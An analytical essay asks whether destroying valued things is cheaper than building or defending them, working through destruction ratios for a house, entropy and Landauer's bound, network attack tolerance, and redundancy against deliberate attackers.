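# Whether destroying valued things is cheaper than building or defending them

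## What is being compared when destruction is called cheap

A book that took ten years to write can burn in minutes, so it is hard to dispute that destroying a book next to a fire is easier than writing it. The claim that destruction is easier is much less obvious for things that somebody defends, copies or spreads over a wide area, and it may be false for a civilisation spread across a galaxy. Most people take the claim for granted, and it also appears in discussions of war, terrorism and the very long-term future. It is often supported by the physical argument that rubble is easier to produce than a working city because matter can form rubble in vastly more ways.

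In *The Great Asymmetry*, an essay published in Science in February 1998, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould named the everyday observation that destroying something can be much faster than building it. He starts with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who was guillotined in 1794. The mathematician Lagrange remarked that the executioners needed only an instant to cut off Lavoisier's head, and that France might not produce another like it in a century. Gould extends the remark to nearly every complex system. Builders have to work in sequence, with each step depending on the ones before, while destruction can take a tiny fraction of the time. He writes that one day of fire at Alexandria wiped out a millennium of knowledge, and that the last moa of New Zealand died in a moment after millions of years of evolution.

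Gould wanted to explain science's bloody record without calling science evil. He suspected that twenty Hitlers ruled over small groups of Europeans a thousand years ago, but they had only bows and battering rams, while a modern one can kill millions in months. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he drew some comfort from the same idea in a New York Times piece, *A Time of Gifts*, which Rethinking Schools reprinted. If a handful of people can do that much damage in a morning, the damage doesn't show how many bad people there are. He put the ratio at 10,000 acts of kindness for each spectacular act of evil.

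Gould's asymmetry concerns time, though. None of his examples includes the cost of the destruction, and some look different when it is included. The guillotine's blade fell in an instant, but only after the National Assembly had commissioned the machine and a revolutionary government had taken control of the French state. One blow killed the last moa, but it ended the species only because all the other moas were already dead. He also picks moments when nobody was resisting effectively.

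### Five costs and two ratios

Take any valued structure, meaning any arrangement of matter, information or people that someone wants to exist (a library, say, or a city). When somebody calls it cheap to destroy, at least five costs could be in play:

- building it in the first place;
- destroying it while nobody resists;
- defending it;
- destroying it in spite of that defence;
- rebuilding it afterwards, possibly from saved plans.

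The **destruction ratio** is the cost of destroying a thing divided by the cost of building it. Destruction is cheaper than building when the ratio is below 1. The ratio can be calculated for the thing undefended or defended, and the two results can be very different.

The **exchange ratio** is what a defender must spend to cancel one more unit of an attacker's spending. If the attacker spends ΔA more and the defender must spend ΔD more to stay as safe as before, the exchange ratio is ΔD/ΔA. If both have the same budget, the defender eventually runs out of money first when the ratio is above 1, and the attacker does when it is below 1.

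A low destruction ratio doesn't imply a high exchange ratio. For example, a single match can burn a stack of banknotes, but a good vault keeps them fairly safe.

### One house

An ordinary American house has a usable figure for nearly every one of these costs. Lynch (2025), in *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024*, a survey for the US home builders' association, puts the average construction cost of a new single-family house at $428,215. The plot adds $91,057, but the plot survives a fire, so it can stay out of the sum. (Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and Lynch warns that the sample isn't representative. The figure is good enough for a ratio.)

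Cities that demolish abandoned houses provide figures for unresisted destruction. The City of Dayton's *Dayton Recovery Plan Demolition Strategy* gives an average demolition cost of $17,865. That makes the destruction ratio about 0.04, or one twenty-fourth. Detroit's costs are roughly similar. The City of Detroit's *Mayor Duggan provides final residential blight removal program report* (2025) lists $265 million for 18,701 demolitions and then $250 million for another 8,277. Because the money also covered other work, those demolitions cost no more than about $14,200 and $30,200 a house, respectively. The true ratio is probably a little higher, because a derelict house is likely to be smaller and plainer than the new one in the survey.

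But Dayton also has to pay to check each building for asbestos and cart the debris away, and the price rises by 30 to 50 percent when a house is too unstable to check. Someone who only wants to destroy the house can skip these steps. If they spend $20 on fuel (an assumption, but the exact number hardly matters), the ratio drops to about one in 21,000.

Security guards in the United States earn a median of $18.28 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 33-9032.00*. At that rate, guarding the house around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, would cost about $160,000 a year in wages alone. After two years and eight months, the owner would have spent as much on guarding the house as on building it. Hardly anyone does this for an ordinary house. Owners rely instead on locks and neighbours, and on police and courts whose cost they share with everyone else.

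That shared defence affects the attacker mainly through the risk of punishment. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed by Type of Crime* gives a mean federal arson sentence of 66 months for fiscal 2025. Police cleared 25.2 percent of arson offences in 2022, according to FBI figures in Drug Policy Facts' *Clearance Rates For US Law Enforcement*. Multiplying the two gives an arsonist something like 16.6 months of expected prison time. Valued at a guard's yearly pay of $38,020, that time is worth roughly $53,000, or about $209,000 if the guard at the door makes capture certain.

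These two sums are crude and have errors in both directions. A cleared case often doesn't end in prison, and the federal figure is based on 77 cases that may well be more serious than most. But most people would want far more than $38,020 to spend a year in prison.

Saved plans do little to reduce the cost of rebuilding a house, because nearly all of that cost is labour and materials. Architecture and engineering make up only $6,480 of the construction cost, or 1.5 percent. The owner also has to clear the rubble, and at Dayton's price for a demolition, the second house costs about $439,600, slightly more than the first. Los Angeles County has been trying ready-made plans since the wildfires of January 2025. LA County Planning's *Pre-Approved standard plans for fire rebuilds* offers owners a shorter review and a lower design bill. In Altadena, where the fire destroyed roughly 6,000 homes,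 owners had filed only about half that number of rebuilding applications by late March 2026 (The Registry SoCal, 2026). With a novel or a computer program, by contrast, nearly all the cost is in writing it rather than in producing another copy.

### What counts as a cost

The destruction ratios already given for the house differ by a factor of about ten thousand, depending on what is included in the calculation.

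| What counts as cost | Destroying | Building | Destruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, with lawful demolition | $17,865 | $428,215 | 0.04 |
| Money, with a fire | $20 (assumed) | $428,215 | 0.00005 |
| Time, with a fire | one night (assumed) | 8.8 months | 0.004 |
| Money and risk of prison, no guard | about $53,000 | $428,215 | 0.12 |
| Money and risk of prison, capture certain | about $209,000 | $428,215 | 0.49 |

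The building time is the US average from permit to completion in the National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026). Gould himself uses time as the measure, and his asymmetry holds up well on that measure.

Every ratio in the table is below 1, so the everyday belief holds for a single house even if a guard always catches the arsonist, but not if that arsonist valued a year of freedom at $80,000. The ratio depends heavily on the attacker. Someone who expects to die in the attack, or doesn't mind prison, assigns no dollar value to the risk of being caught, which lowers the ratio from 0.12 back to 0.00005. The same lock and police force give much less protection against such a person.

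The exchange ratio changes even more. Suppose one attack comes each year, on a night the owner can't predict, and one extra guard offsets one extra intruder. The attacker pays a second intruder a guard's wage for one eight-hour night, while the owner has to keep a second guard on duty around the clock all year. Counting wages alone, the owner spends 1,095 times as much as the attacker. Counting the second intruder's expected prison time as well, with everything else unchanged, lowers the ratio to about 3. If the guards catch everyone, the ratio is about 0.8, which favors the owner.

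Building and destroying can also be compared by the skill or energy each requires. Building a house takes roofers, plumbers, electricians and a dozen other trades, while burning one takes a single person with no training, which increases the number of possible attackers. Burning a timber house also requires little energy from the attacker, because the house itself is nearly all the fuel. Energy is the natural unit for planets and galaxies, which have no market prices.

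A low ratio also doesn't mean that destruction happens often. The FBI's *Arson Offenses* (2025) counts 65,795 reported offences in 2024, or 20.2 per 100,000 people, though almost any adult in the country could burn down a house for the price of a meal. Fear of prison explains some of that restraint, but probably more of it comes from how few people want to burn houses down, which is Gould's point about kindness. That point is less reassuring when somebody stands to gain from the destruction or from threatening it.

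### Destroying a good thing and creating a bad one

Burning down a library removes something good, and the loss can't exceed the library's value. Disvalue is something that someone wants not to exist, such as suffering, rather than the mere absence of something good. But a person can keep producing disvalue for as long as the resources last.

*Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 Forethought essay by the researcher Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. She doesn't have to attack anything Bob owns. She could breed the animals on her own land, where guards around Bob's property couldn't protect them.

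So the destruction ratio is the wrong measure for Alice's threat. She proposes to build something, with cages and feed to pay for, and if destruction is cheap then her project is easy to wreck, provided Bob can get at it. The relevant comparison is between the cost of making a bad thing and the cost of making enough good to outweigh it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say some bads may turn out to be much cheaper than the goods that would compensate for them, but they give no figures. On some moral views, a given amount of suffering counts for more than the same amount of happiness, so outweighing it would cost more even if the two cost the same to produce.

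### The long-term future

When people ask these questions about the far future, they often refer to technological maturity, the condition in which a civilisation has developed nearly every useful technology that physics allows. From then on, neither an attacker nor a defender can expect to gain an advantage from a new invention, so any advantage has to come from the laws of physics or from having more resources.

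A galaxy-spanning civilisation is one that can use most of its galaxy's energy. It matches Type III on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes his original wording, which puts a Type III civilisation's energy use at about 4 × 10<sup>44</sup> ergs a second. That is 10<sup>25</sup> times the figure for a civilisation near the Earth's level in the 1960s.

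The cost of destruction matters on that scale because it affects bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right values, and they put more hope in trade between groups that want different things. Environmentalists might keep the Earth as it is while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they care about. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill calls such trade the most likely route to a near-best future and lists threats among the three big obstacles to it. A group that can easily ruin what others value, or easily make what they hate, can demand resources in return for holding back. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, according to views that weigh bads more heavily than goods, most of the value of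 the future could be lost if groups carry out even a few such threats. Even if nobody carries one out, people too decent to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't looked into threats in depth, and they don't estimate what resources it would take to carry one out against a civilisation that had prepared for it.

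## The argument from entropy

According to the argument from entropy, destroying is cheaper than building because matter can form rubble in far more ways than it can form a city. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many ways a thing's particles could be arranged without a noticeable difference, and under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. A destroyer therefore seems to work with this tendency and a builder against it. The law isn't in doubt, but the inference from it to costs is the weak point of the argument.

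### Counting arrangements

The University of Oxford's *How To Measure Disorder* introduces entropy with a toy universe of four atoms on a three-by-three grid. The first atom can go in any of nine places, the second in any of the remaining eight, and so on, which gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 arrangements. Four atoms packed into a two-by-two square count as a crystal, and anything else counts as a gas. The square can sit in four positions on the grid, and the atoms can fill it in 24 orders, so 96 arrangements are crystals and 2,928 are gases. If the atoms hop at random, they will form a gas about 97 percent of the time, even though nothing pushes them apart.

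Physicists write W for the number of arrangements that look the same from outside, and define entropy as

S = k ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. (Ludwig Boltzmann has the formula on his tombstone, but the chemist Frank Lambert finds no evidence that he ever saw it. Max Planck published it.) The logarithm is there so that entropies add up. Two boxes with W₁ and W₂ arrangements have W₁ × W₂ between them, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

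In the toy universe, the gas has only about 4.7 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin more entropy than the crystal, and a random shuffle produces a crystal about one time in 32. In a handful of matter, with roughly 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, the chance of a shuffle producing a crystal is so small that no one can expect ever to see it happen.

### From counting to cheap destruction

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, applies this argument to everyday life. The states of a system that people find useful are a "tiny sliver" of all the possible ones, so a random disturbance will probably leave it less useful than before. A sand castle won't be there tomorrow, because wind, waves, seagulls and children are far more likely to push the grains into some other shape than into a castle. He also quotes the Texas politician Sam Rayburn, who said that any jackass can kick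 down a barn but it takes a carpenter to build one.

Pinker isn't trying to price destruction. He wants to show that misfortune and poverty don't need a culprit. To get from his sand castle to a claim about cost takes something like the following:

1. Of all the ways to arrange some matter, people value only a few.
2. Undirected disturbance moves matter towards the more numerous arrangements.
3. So a destroyer can use undirected disturbance while a builder needs directed work, and destroying therefore costs less.

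A version of the same reasoning appears in ethics. MacAskill has argued for optimism about the future on the grounds that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2024) grant him this, but point out that if things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, accidents and side effects will mostly make things worse. They think a simple mistake could produce a hell but would hardly ever produce a paradise.

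### Valued by whom, and how exactly

The claim that valued arrangements are rare depends on how people group arrangements. The physicist Dan Styer notes that any exactly specified arrangement has W = 1, meaning that only one arrangement fits the description, and therefore has zero entropy. One particular heap of sand, specified grain by grain, is as rare as one particular castle. Styer (2019), in *Entropy as Disorder*, concludes that asking for the entropy of a single configuration is uninteresting, because what matters is the size of the pool it came from. Heaps are common only because people treat all heaps as interchangeable.

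In the toy universe, 24 of the 3,024 arrangements (0.8 percent) satisfy somebody who wants a crystal in the top left corner, while 1,344 (44 percent) satisfy somebody who only wants an atom in the top left place. If somebody wants a gas, a random shuffle is far more likely to turn a crystal into a gas than to spoil a gas that is already there.

People also cannot reliably tell by looking which pool of arrangements is larger. Styer had a computer scatter 169 squares over 1,225 sites in two ways, once freely and once with a rule that no two squares could be neighbours. The clumpy picture came from the free method, which has more entropy because the rule excludes a great many arrangements. But when Styer showed both pictures to hundreds of people, including physicists, most thought the smooth, even one came from the pool with more entropy. He calls disorder "a matter of opinion" and cites, among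 other evidence, two art critics, one of whom saw deliberate disorder in a Jackson Pollock painting while the other saw a strong basic structure.

The claim still holds for complicated things, though. Suppose a book contains 10<sup>7</sup> bits, roughly 200,000 words of plain text, and a reader accepts errors in 1 percent of them. About one letter in thirteen is then wrong, but the text is still readable. This tolerance raises the number of acceptable versions from one to about 2<sup>800,000</sup>, which is still only one part in 2<sup>9,200,000</sup> of all possible texts of that length, so it barely weakens the argument. Only a very loose specification would weaken it much, such as the one for a heap of gravel, which shaking doesn't make worse.

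### Disturbances that don't destroy

Many disturbances also leave valued things intact. Burning a book raises entropy, but books last for centuries in air rich in oxygen because paper has to get hot before it will burn. At room temperature, the motion of molecules almost never supplies enough energy in one spot. Lambert, in *Obstructions to the second law make life possible*, treats barriers of this sort as the reason living things can exist.

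Heat overcomes a barrier of height E on only about e<sup>-E/kT</sup> of tries, where T is the temperature in kelvin, so protecting against it takes little energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a transistor needs a barrier of very roughly 10 to 100 times kT to hold a bit reliably. About one try in 22,000 gets over a barrier of 10 kT, and about one in 10<sup>43</sup> gets over a barrier of 100 kT. Making the barrier ten times higher therefore makes a crossing about 10<sup>39</sup> times less likely.

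The energy barrier that keeps paper from igniting at room temperature does not protect a book from a person with a match. The match ignites one corner of a page, and the heat from the burning paper ignites the rest. Such a barrier mostly narrows who or what can destroy the book, ruling out random warmth but not an arsonist or a bolt of lightning.

Repair can also counter entropy. The second law covers isolated systems, and a living body isn't one, because it takes in food and gives off heat. It can also close its own cuts. Pinker himself describes life as using energy and information to push entropy back. DRAM, the standard working memory of a computer, does something similar. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, note that the chip therefore has to be refreshed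 by reading its bits and writing them back many times a second. Undirected disturbance acts on the chip all the time, but the data stay intact as long as the chip has power to keep refreshing them.

### A planet builds itself

Styer opens his essay with a bottle of salad dressing. Left alone, the dressing settles into a layer of oil on a layer of vinegar, and it does so again after being shaken. The layered arrangement, though neat, has the most entropy.

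Gravity does this on a much larger scale. Without it, matter tends to even out. Egan and Lineweaver, in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009), point out that strongly gravitating matter does the opposite and grows lumpier. It is tempting to conclude that a lump simply has more entropy than a cloud, and many writers do. But Wallace (2009), in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, argues that the collapsing matter itself usually loses entropy. He gives the entropy of N gas particles in a ball of radius R, with total kinetic energy K, as

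S = Nk (3 ln R + <sup>3</sup>/<sub>2</sub> ln K + constant)

Shrinking the ball lowers the first term, and heating it raises the second. In a cloud whose heat holds it up against its own gravity, K is proportional to 1/R, so the two terms combine to <sup>3</sup>/<sub>2</sub> ln R, which falls as the cloud contracts. Total entropy still rises, because the heat and light the cloud gives off carry away more entropy than the cloud loses. An orderly object can therefore form without anyone directing it, as long as the heat can escape.

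The energy involved is easy to work out for the Earth. McGill University's *Interior heat and temperature*, a set of lecture notes, adds it up layer by layer. A small mass dm that falls from far away onto a growing ball of mass m and radius r releases Gm dm/r, where G is the gravitational constant. Summed over all the layers of a uniform ball, that comes to

E = 3GM² / 5R

where M and R are the mass and radius of the finished planet. For the Earth, E is 2.24 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules. If the young planet had kept all of it as heat, its temperature would have started at about 37,000°C, but more than 95 percent probably radiated into space as the Earth formed.

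Anyone who wants to take the Earth apart has to put that energy back. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* uses the same formula for moving the pieces infinitely far from one another, and gets about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, or a sixtieth of what the Sun gives off in a year. Here destruction is by far the expensive direction. In energy terms the destruction ratio doesn't even make sense, because assembling the planet costs less than nothing. (Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, would be an exception, since it might need only a tiny amount of energy to start.)

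This counterexample is limited because most of what people value about the Earth is on or near its surface, including ordinary fragile objects such as cities. According to Scientific American, a large asteroid could melt the crust and leave the planet uninhabitable without coming close to breaking it up.

### Somebody has to aim

The third premise, the only one that mentions cost, is the weakest, because bringing a disturbance to a chosen target at a chosen time takes directed work. Wind and waves will eventually flatten every sand castle on the beach, but a child who wants her brother's castle gone before lunch has to walk over and kick it. Likewise, Rayburn's jackass has to be standing next to the barn to kick it down.

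Persson and Savulescu correctly observe that almost any driver could plough into a crowd today, while hardly any will get the chance to save as many lives. But the driver has to steer into the crowd, and their counting argument fits accidents much better because those aren't aimed.

A defender of the premise could reply that aiming at something takes far less information than building it, and this is probably the best version of the argument. A house covers perhaps 150 square metres of the Earth's 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres of land, or about one part in 10<sup>12</sup>, so locating it takes 40 bits. Specifying where every beam, pipe and wire goes surely takes many thousands of times more.

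But some bits cost more than others. The arsonist gets those 40 for free from a street address. Locating a missile submarine in the ocean takes about as many, and navies spend fortunes trying to obtain them. Knowing the address may not be enough if somebody is guarding the house. In the earlier example, a guard who made capture certain raised the cost of burning the house from $20 for fuel to about $209,000, though the fire would have increased entropy by the same amount.

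### A book and a cup of water

Bigger losses don't go with bigger changes in entropy, so entropy doesn't measure the cost of destruction or how much destruction has taken place.

The exact text of the 10<sup>7</sup>-bit book has W = 1. If somebody scrambles it completely, it could be any of 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> texts, so its entropy rises by 10<sup>7</sup> × k ln 2, or about 10<sup>-16</sup> joules per kelvin. Water has a heat capacity of about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree, according to McGill University, so warming a 250-gram cup of it from 20 to 21°C takes 1,045 joules. The water's entropy rises by the heat divided by the absolute temperature, 1,045/293, or about 3.6 joules per kelvin, which is as much as scrambling about 37 million billion such books.

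Burning the book raises entropy much more than scrambling it does, but nearly all of the increase comes from the paper. Burning a blank notebook or a book of gibberish of the same weight would raise entropy by almost the same amount. The increase is also the same whether the book is the only copy of a masterpiece or one of a million reprints, though the cost of replacing it differs greatly.

### The least energy it takes to erase a bit

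One result does tie information to energy, and people sometimes cite it as though it settled what destruction must cost. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so W drops from 2 to 1 and the entropy of the bit drops by k ln 2. The total can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, usually as heat. At temperature T the heat is at least

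kT ln 2

or about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at room temperature. This is Landauer's bound, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked it out in 1961. For the whole book it comes to about 3 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules.

Landauer's bound applies to a kind of destruction, not to writing as such. Physicist Charles Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) explains that there is no minimum energy for copying data onto a blank register or for erasing one of two copies known to be identical, but there is one for wiping the only copy. A destroyer who doesn't need the memory to be blank afterwards can avoid the bound by letting the bits drift at random. So if Landauer's bound determined the energy actually used, copying a book would take slightly less energy than wiping the last copy.

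It isn't anywhere near the real price. The figures for actual chips in the table come from Ho and colleagues.

| Per bit | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound at room temperature | 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> | 1 |
| Barrier for holding a bit reliably | 4 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | about 14 to 140 |
| Storing a bit in DRAM | 10<sup>-14</sup> | about 3.5 million |
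| Accessing a bit in DRAM | 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | about 1.7 billion |

Part of the gap arises because computers have to erase bits in a finite time. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any finite-time erasure releases more heat than the bound. Much of the rest comes from charging the wires that the chip uses to reach the bit.

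The memory cell itself also wastes energy. A capacitor of capacitance C at voltage V stores CV²/2 of energy when it holds a 1, and the standard way of erasing it releases all of that energy as heat. A cell that already holds a 0 has no stored energy to release, so the average is CV²/4. At the lower of the two voltages that Chen and Limmer simulated in detail, this is about 22 kT, or more than 30 times the bound. Their simulated cell was far smaller than those in real chips. They found that changing the voltages slowly and in the right order would save most of the heat in DRAM. In SRAM, a faster type of memory that draws power just to hold its bits, changing the voltages too slowly also wastes energy.

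Erasing a real DRAM cell releases more heat than the Landauer bound, however slowly it is done. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) built a silicon DRAM cell in which they could count single electrons. They erased it nearly 2,000 times at a given setting and gave the charge as long as it needed to settle. The heat always exceeded the bound, and erasure became less efficient as they made it more reliable. They attribute this to the fact that a DRAM cell holding a 0 or a 1 is out of balance from the start, so charge rushes out when the transistor opens and wastes energy even if the rest of the operation is slow. The experiments aimed at reaching the bound that Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) review in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* mostly use more exotic systems, such as single trapped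 ions or particles suspended in liquid.

Writing a bit to memory takes about as much energy as erasing it, because charging a capacitor abruptly wastes about as much energy as the capacitor ends up storing, and the bit travels over the same wires in both cases. At 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> joules a bit, storing the book and wiping it each take about 0.00005 joules. Measured this way, the destruction ratio of a stored book is close to 1.

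The book takes so much energy to produce because the author has to work out which text to write. If the author spent ten years on it at 2,000 hours a year, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, the thinking alone took about 1.4 billion joules. No formula containing W gives that number. If one copy survives, nobody has to use that energy again.

### Where the argument still works

The argument from entropy partly explains why finely specified, unprotected things, such as a sand castle or the only manuscript of a novel, are easy to destroy. Almost any disturbance strong enough to change them will make them worse, so a destroyer doesn't have to understand them, just as someone who can't read can burn down a library. This advantage is separate from the fact that complex things often fail when a single necessary part does. But counting arrangements only shows that a disturbance will probably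 do harm. It can't be used to work out whether the destruction ratio of a house is 0.04 or 0.00005.

The argument from entropy does not help to determine whether destroying a thing is easier than defending it, as a dispute in ethics illustrates. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. The philosopher John Harris had attacked this claim in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* with counterexamples that were all cases of defence: a passenger who stopped a terrorist, and vaccines, which can end a disease for good and so may save at least as many people as the disease would have killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that few people are ever in a position to stop a terrorist. They also point out that the campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, that making a vaccine takes more medical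 knowledge than spreading an infection, and that an attacker could use a disease for which no good vaccine exists. These are claims about time, skill and available weapons, which can be assessed without counting arrangements of atoms.

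## Why complex goods break easily, and what copies and repair change

A car won't run without its fuel pump, even if every other part works. Many complicated things are like this, so a destroyer can disable them by breaking a single part. This advantage over the builder, who has to get every part right, doesn't depend on counting arrangements of atoms.

### One part in a hundred

Suppose a machine needs all 100 of its parts, and each part has a 99 percent chance of lasting the year. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole machine lasts the year is

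0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.37

The same calculation gives 0.90 for a machine with 10 parts and 0.00004 for one with 1,000. A builder can make up for extra parts by making each one more reliable, but the reliability required of each part rises quickly. A 1,000-part machine needs parts with a 99.9 percent chance of lasting the year to be as reliable as the 100-part machine.

These chances matter less to a deliberate attacker, who has to break only one part. If all the parts cost the same to make, and breaking a part costs as much as making it, the machine's destruction ratio is 0.01. The true ratio is probably lower, because the attacker can pick the flimsiest part.

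But the owner still has 99 good parts and can fix the machine for the price of the hundredth, so repair is as cheap as the attack. The loss lasts only if nobody can replace the broken part, or if the rest decays in the meantime. Both were true of Lavoisier, which is partly why Gould's example is striking.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill apply similar arithmetic to the value of the future. They ask why a single flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future, such as one full of happy, free people who are all clones. One possible answer is that value is a product of factors like happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each of N independent factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor therefore averages one half, and the expected value of their product is 2<sup>-N</sup>, or about 0.03 for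 five factors. They also give six scores (0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87) that average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

They are discussing moral mistakes rather than attacks, but if the model is right, someone can deliberately ruin a future by reducing whichever factor is easiest to lower. Repair is just as powerful in the model, since raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would lift the product from 0.021 to 0.64. But nobody has shown that value multiplies this way. If the six scores were added instead, wiping one out would remove at most about a fifth of the total.

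### Hubs and links

Most large systems fall between a machine that needs every part and a heap of gravel that needs no particular piece. Networks are useful for studying such systems because a researcher can delete parts of a network in a computer model and see what stays connected.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the "exponential" network, links join nodes at random, so nearly all nodes have about the same number of links. The "scale-free" network grows one node at a time, and each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs while most have only a few links. Albert and colleagues deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two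 nodes.

Deleting 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't lengthen the average path, but deleting the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the exponential network, which has no hubs, the choice of nodes made little difference. When the most-linked nodes were attacked first, the scale-free network broke into small pieces after losing 18 percent of its nodes, and the exponential network after losing 28 percent. Random losses broke up the exponential network at about the same point as an attack, but the scale-free network only shrank gradually.

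The difference between random loss and attack was even greater in real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, random losses of up to 2.5 percent had no effect on path length, but the network broke up after an attack removed about 3 percent, or fewer than 200 nodes. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after an attack removed 6.7 percent of them. Ecosystems seem to behave similarly. According to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, food webs hold together until random losses reach about 95 percent of species, but fall apart once the most connected 20 percent or so are lost.

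These experiments all count nodes, which assumes that a hub costs no more to remove than any other node. That is implausible for an airport or a data centre. In *Generalized Network Dismantling*, Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018) instead set the cost of removing a node by its number of links. They tested Min-Sum, a leading algorithm for breaking up a network by removing as few nodes as possible, on an online social network for hamster owners. Min-Sum shrank the largest connected piece to 80 percent of its original size by removing only 5 percent of the nodes. But those nodes had 40 percent of the links, and at the same cost, removing nodes at random would have shrunk the piece to about 75 percent. An algorithm that Ren and colleagues designed to avoid expensive hubs shrank it to 62 percent.

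They also worked out what share of all the links in each of four other networks must be removed to cut the network's largest piece to half its size.

| Network | Nodes | Cost with the new algorithm | Cost with the best earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People linked by crimes | 754 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| People linked by corruption cases | 309 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Pokec, a social network | 1.63 million | 0.69 | 0.91 |

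If cutting a link costs as much as making one, these shares are also destruction ratios. They range from 0.03 to 0.69, so the attacker's advantage is large in one network and rather small in another. Complete break-up is also expensive when the attacker's cost depends on the number of links cut. In *Network higher-order structure dismantling* (2024), it required cutting 48 percent of the links in a random network averaging 3.5 links per node, and 68 percent in a scale-free network averaging 6. Costs generally rose with density, because extra links give traffic more ways around a gap.

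These simulated networks could not repair themselves or add new links during the attack, so they probably look weaker than real ones. The attacker also had a complete and accurate map of each network.

### Fuel that the target supplies

Connections can also help the attacker, because damage sometimes spreads along them. Fire is the clearest case. Davis and Weinstein recount in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that on the night of 9 March 1945, more than 300 American bombers dropped 1.7 kilotons of napalm incendiaries on Tokyo. The fires burned 16 square miles of the city and killed at least 80,000 people.

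Spread over that area, the incendiaries come to about 40 grams per square metre. If we assume that each square metre held 20 kilograms of timber, paper and straw, Tokyo contained nearly 500 times as much fuel as the bombers dropped. A week without rain and a wind of 25 miles an hour also helped the fires spread. The attack as a whole was expensive, since the United States had to build the bombers and capture islands within range of Japan before it could drop any napalm. But once the fires had started, the damage no longer depended on how much the bombers could carry.

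Earlier fires can also make a target harder to burn. American bombers hit Nagoya early in the campaign, and the strips those raids burned acted as firebreaks. Davis and Weinstein write that later raids could hardly start a highly destructive firestorm there.

In a fire or an epidemic, the defender wants to cut the network into pieces. Ren and colleagues offer their algorithm partly for this purpose. They tested it on the world's airports, measuring each closure by the number of passengers it would turn away. The algorithm shrank the largest connected piece to 80 percent by closing airports with 6 percent of all passengers, while Min-Sum had to close airports with 25 percent. A health authority trying to slow a pandemic would much prefer to turn away fewer passengers.

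### Spare parts

A builder can answer the problem of necessary parts by adding spares. Take the 100-part machine again and give it three copies of each part, any one of which is enough. All three copies of a part fail with probability 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million, so the machine lasts the year with probability

(1 − 0.000001)<sup>100</sup> = 0.9999

A machine with three copies of every part costs three times as much as a machine with one of each and is about 6,000 times less likely to fail. Sp’are parts also work far better than spare machines. Three complete machines cost the same, but if their owner can't swap parts between them, the chance that at least one lasts the year is only 75 percent.

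Against a deliberate attacker, most of this improvement disappears. An attacker can stop the machine with spares by breaking all three copies of one part, or stop three separate machines by breaking one part in each. Either way, the attacker breaks 3 parts out of 300. That is three times as many as before, but the owner also had to build three times as many, so the destruction ratio is still 0.01, the same as with no spares.

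The difference comes from the assumption of independence. Multiplying 0.01 by itself three times is correct only if the failure of one copy makes the others no more likely to fail. This does not hold against an attacker, who will move on to the next copy after breaking one.

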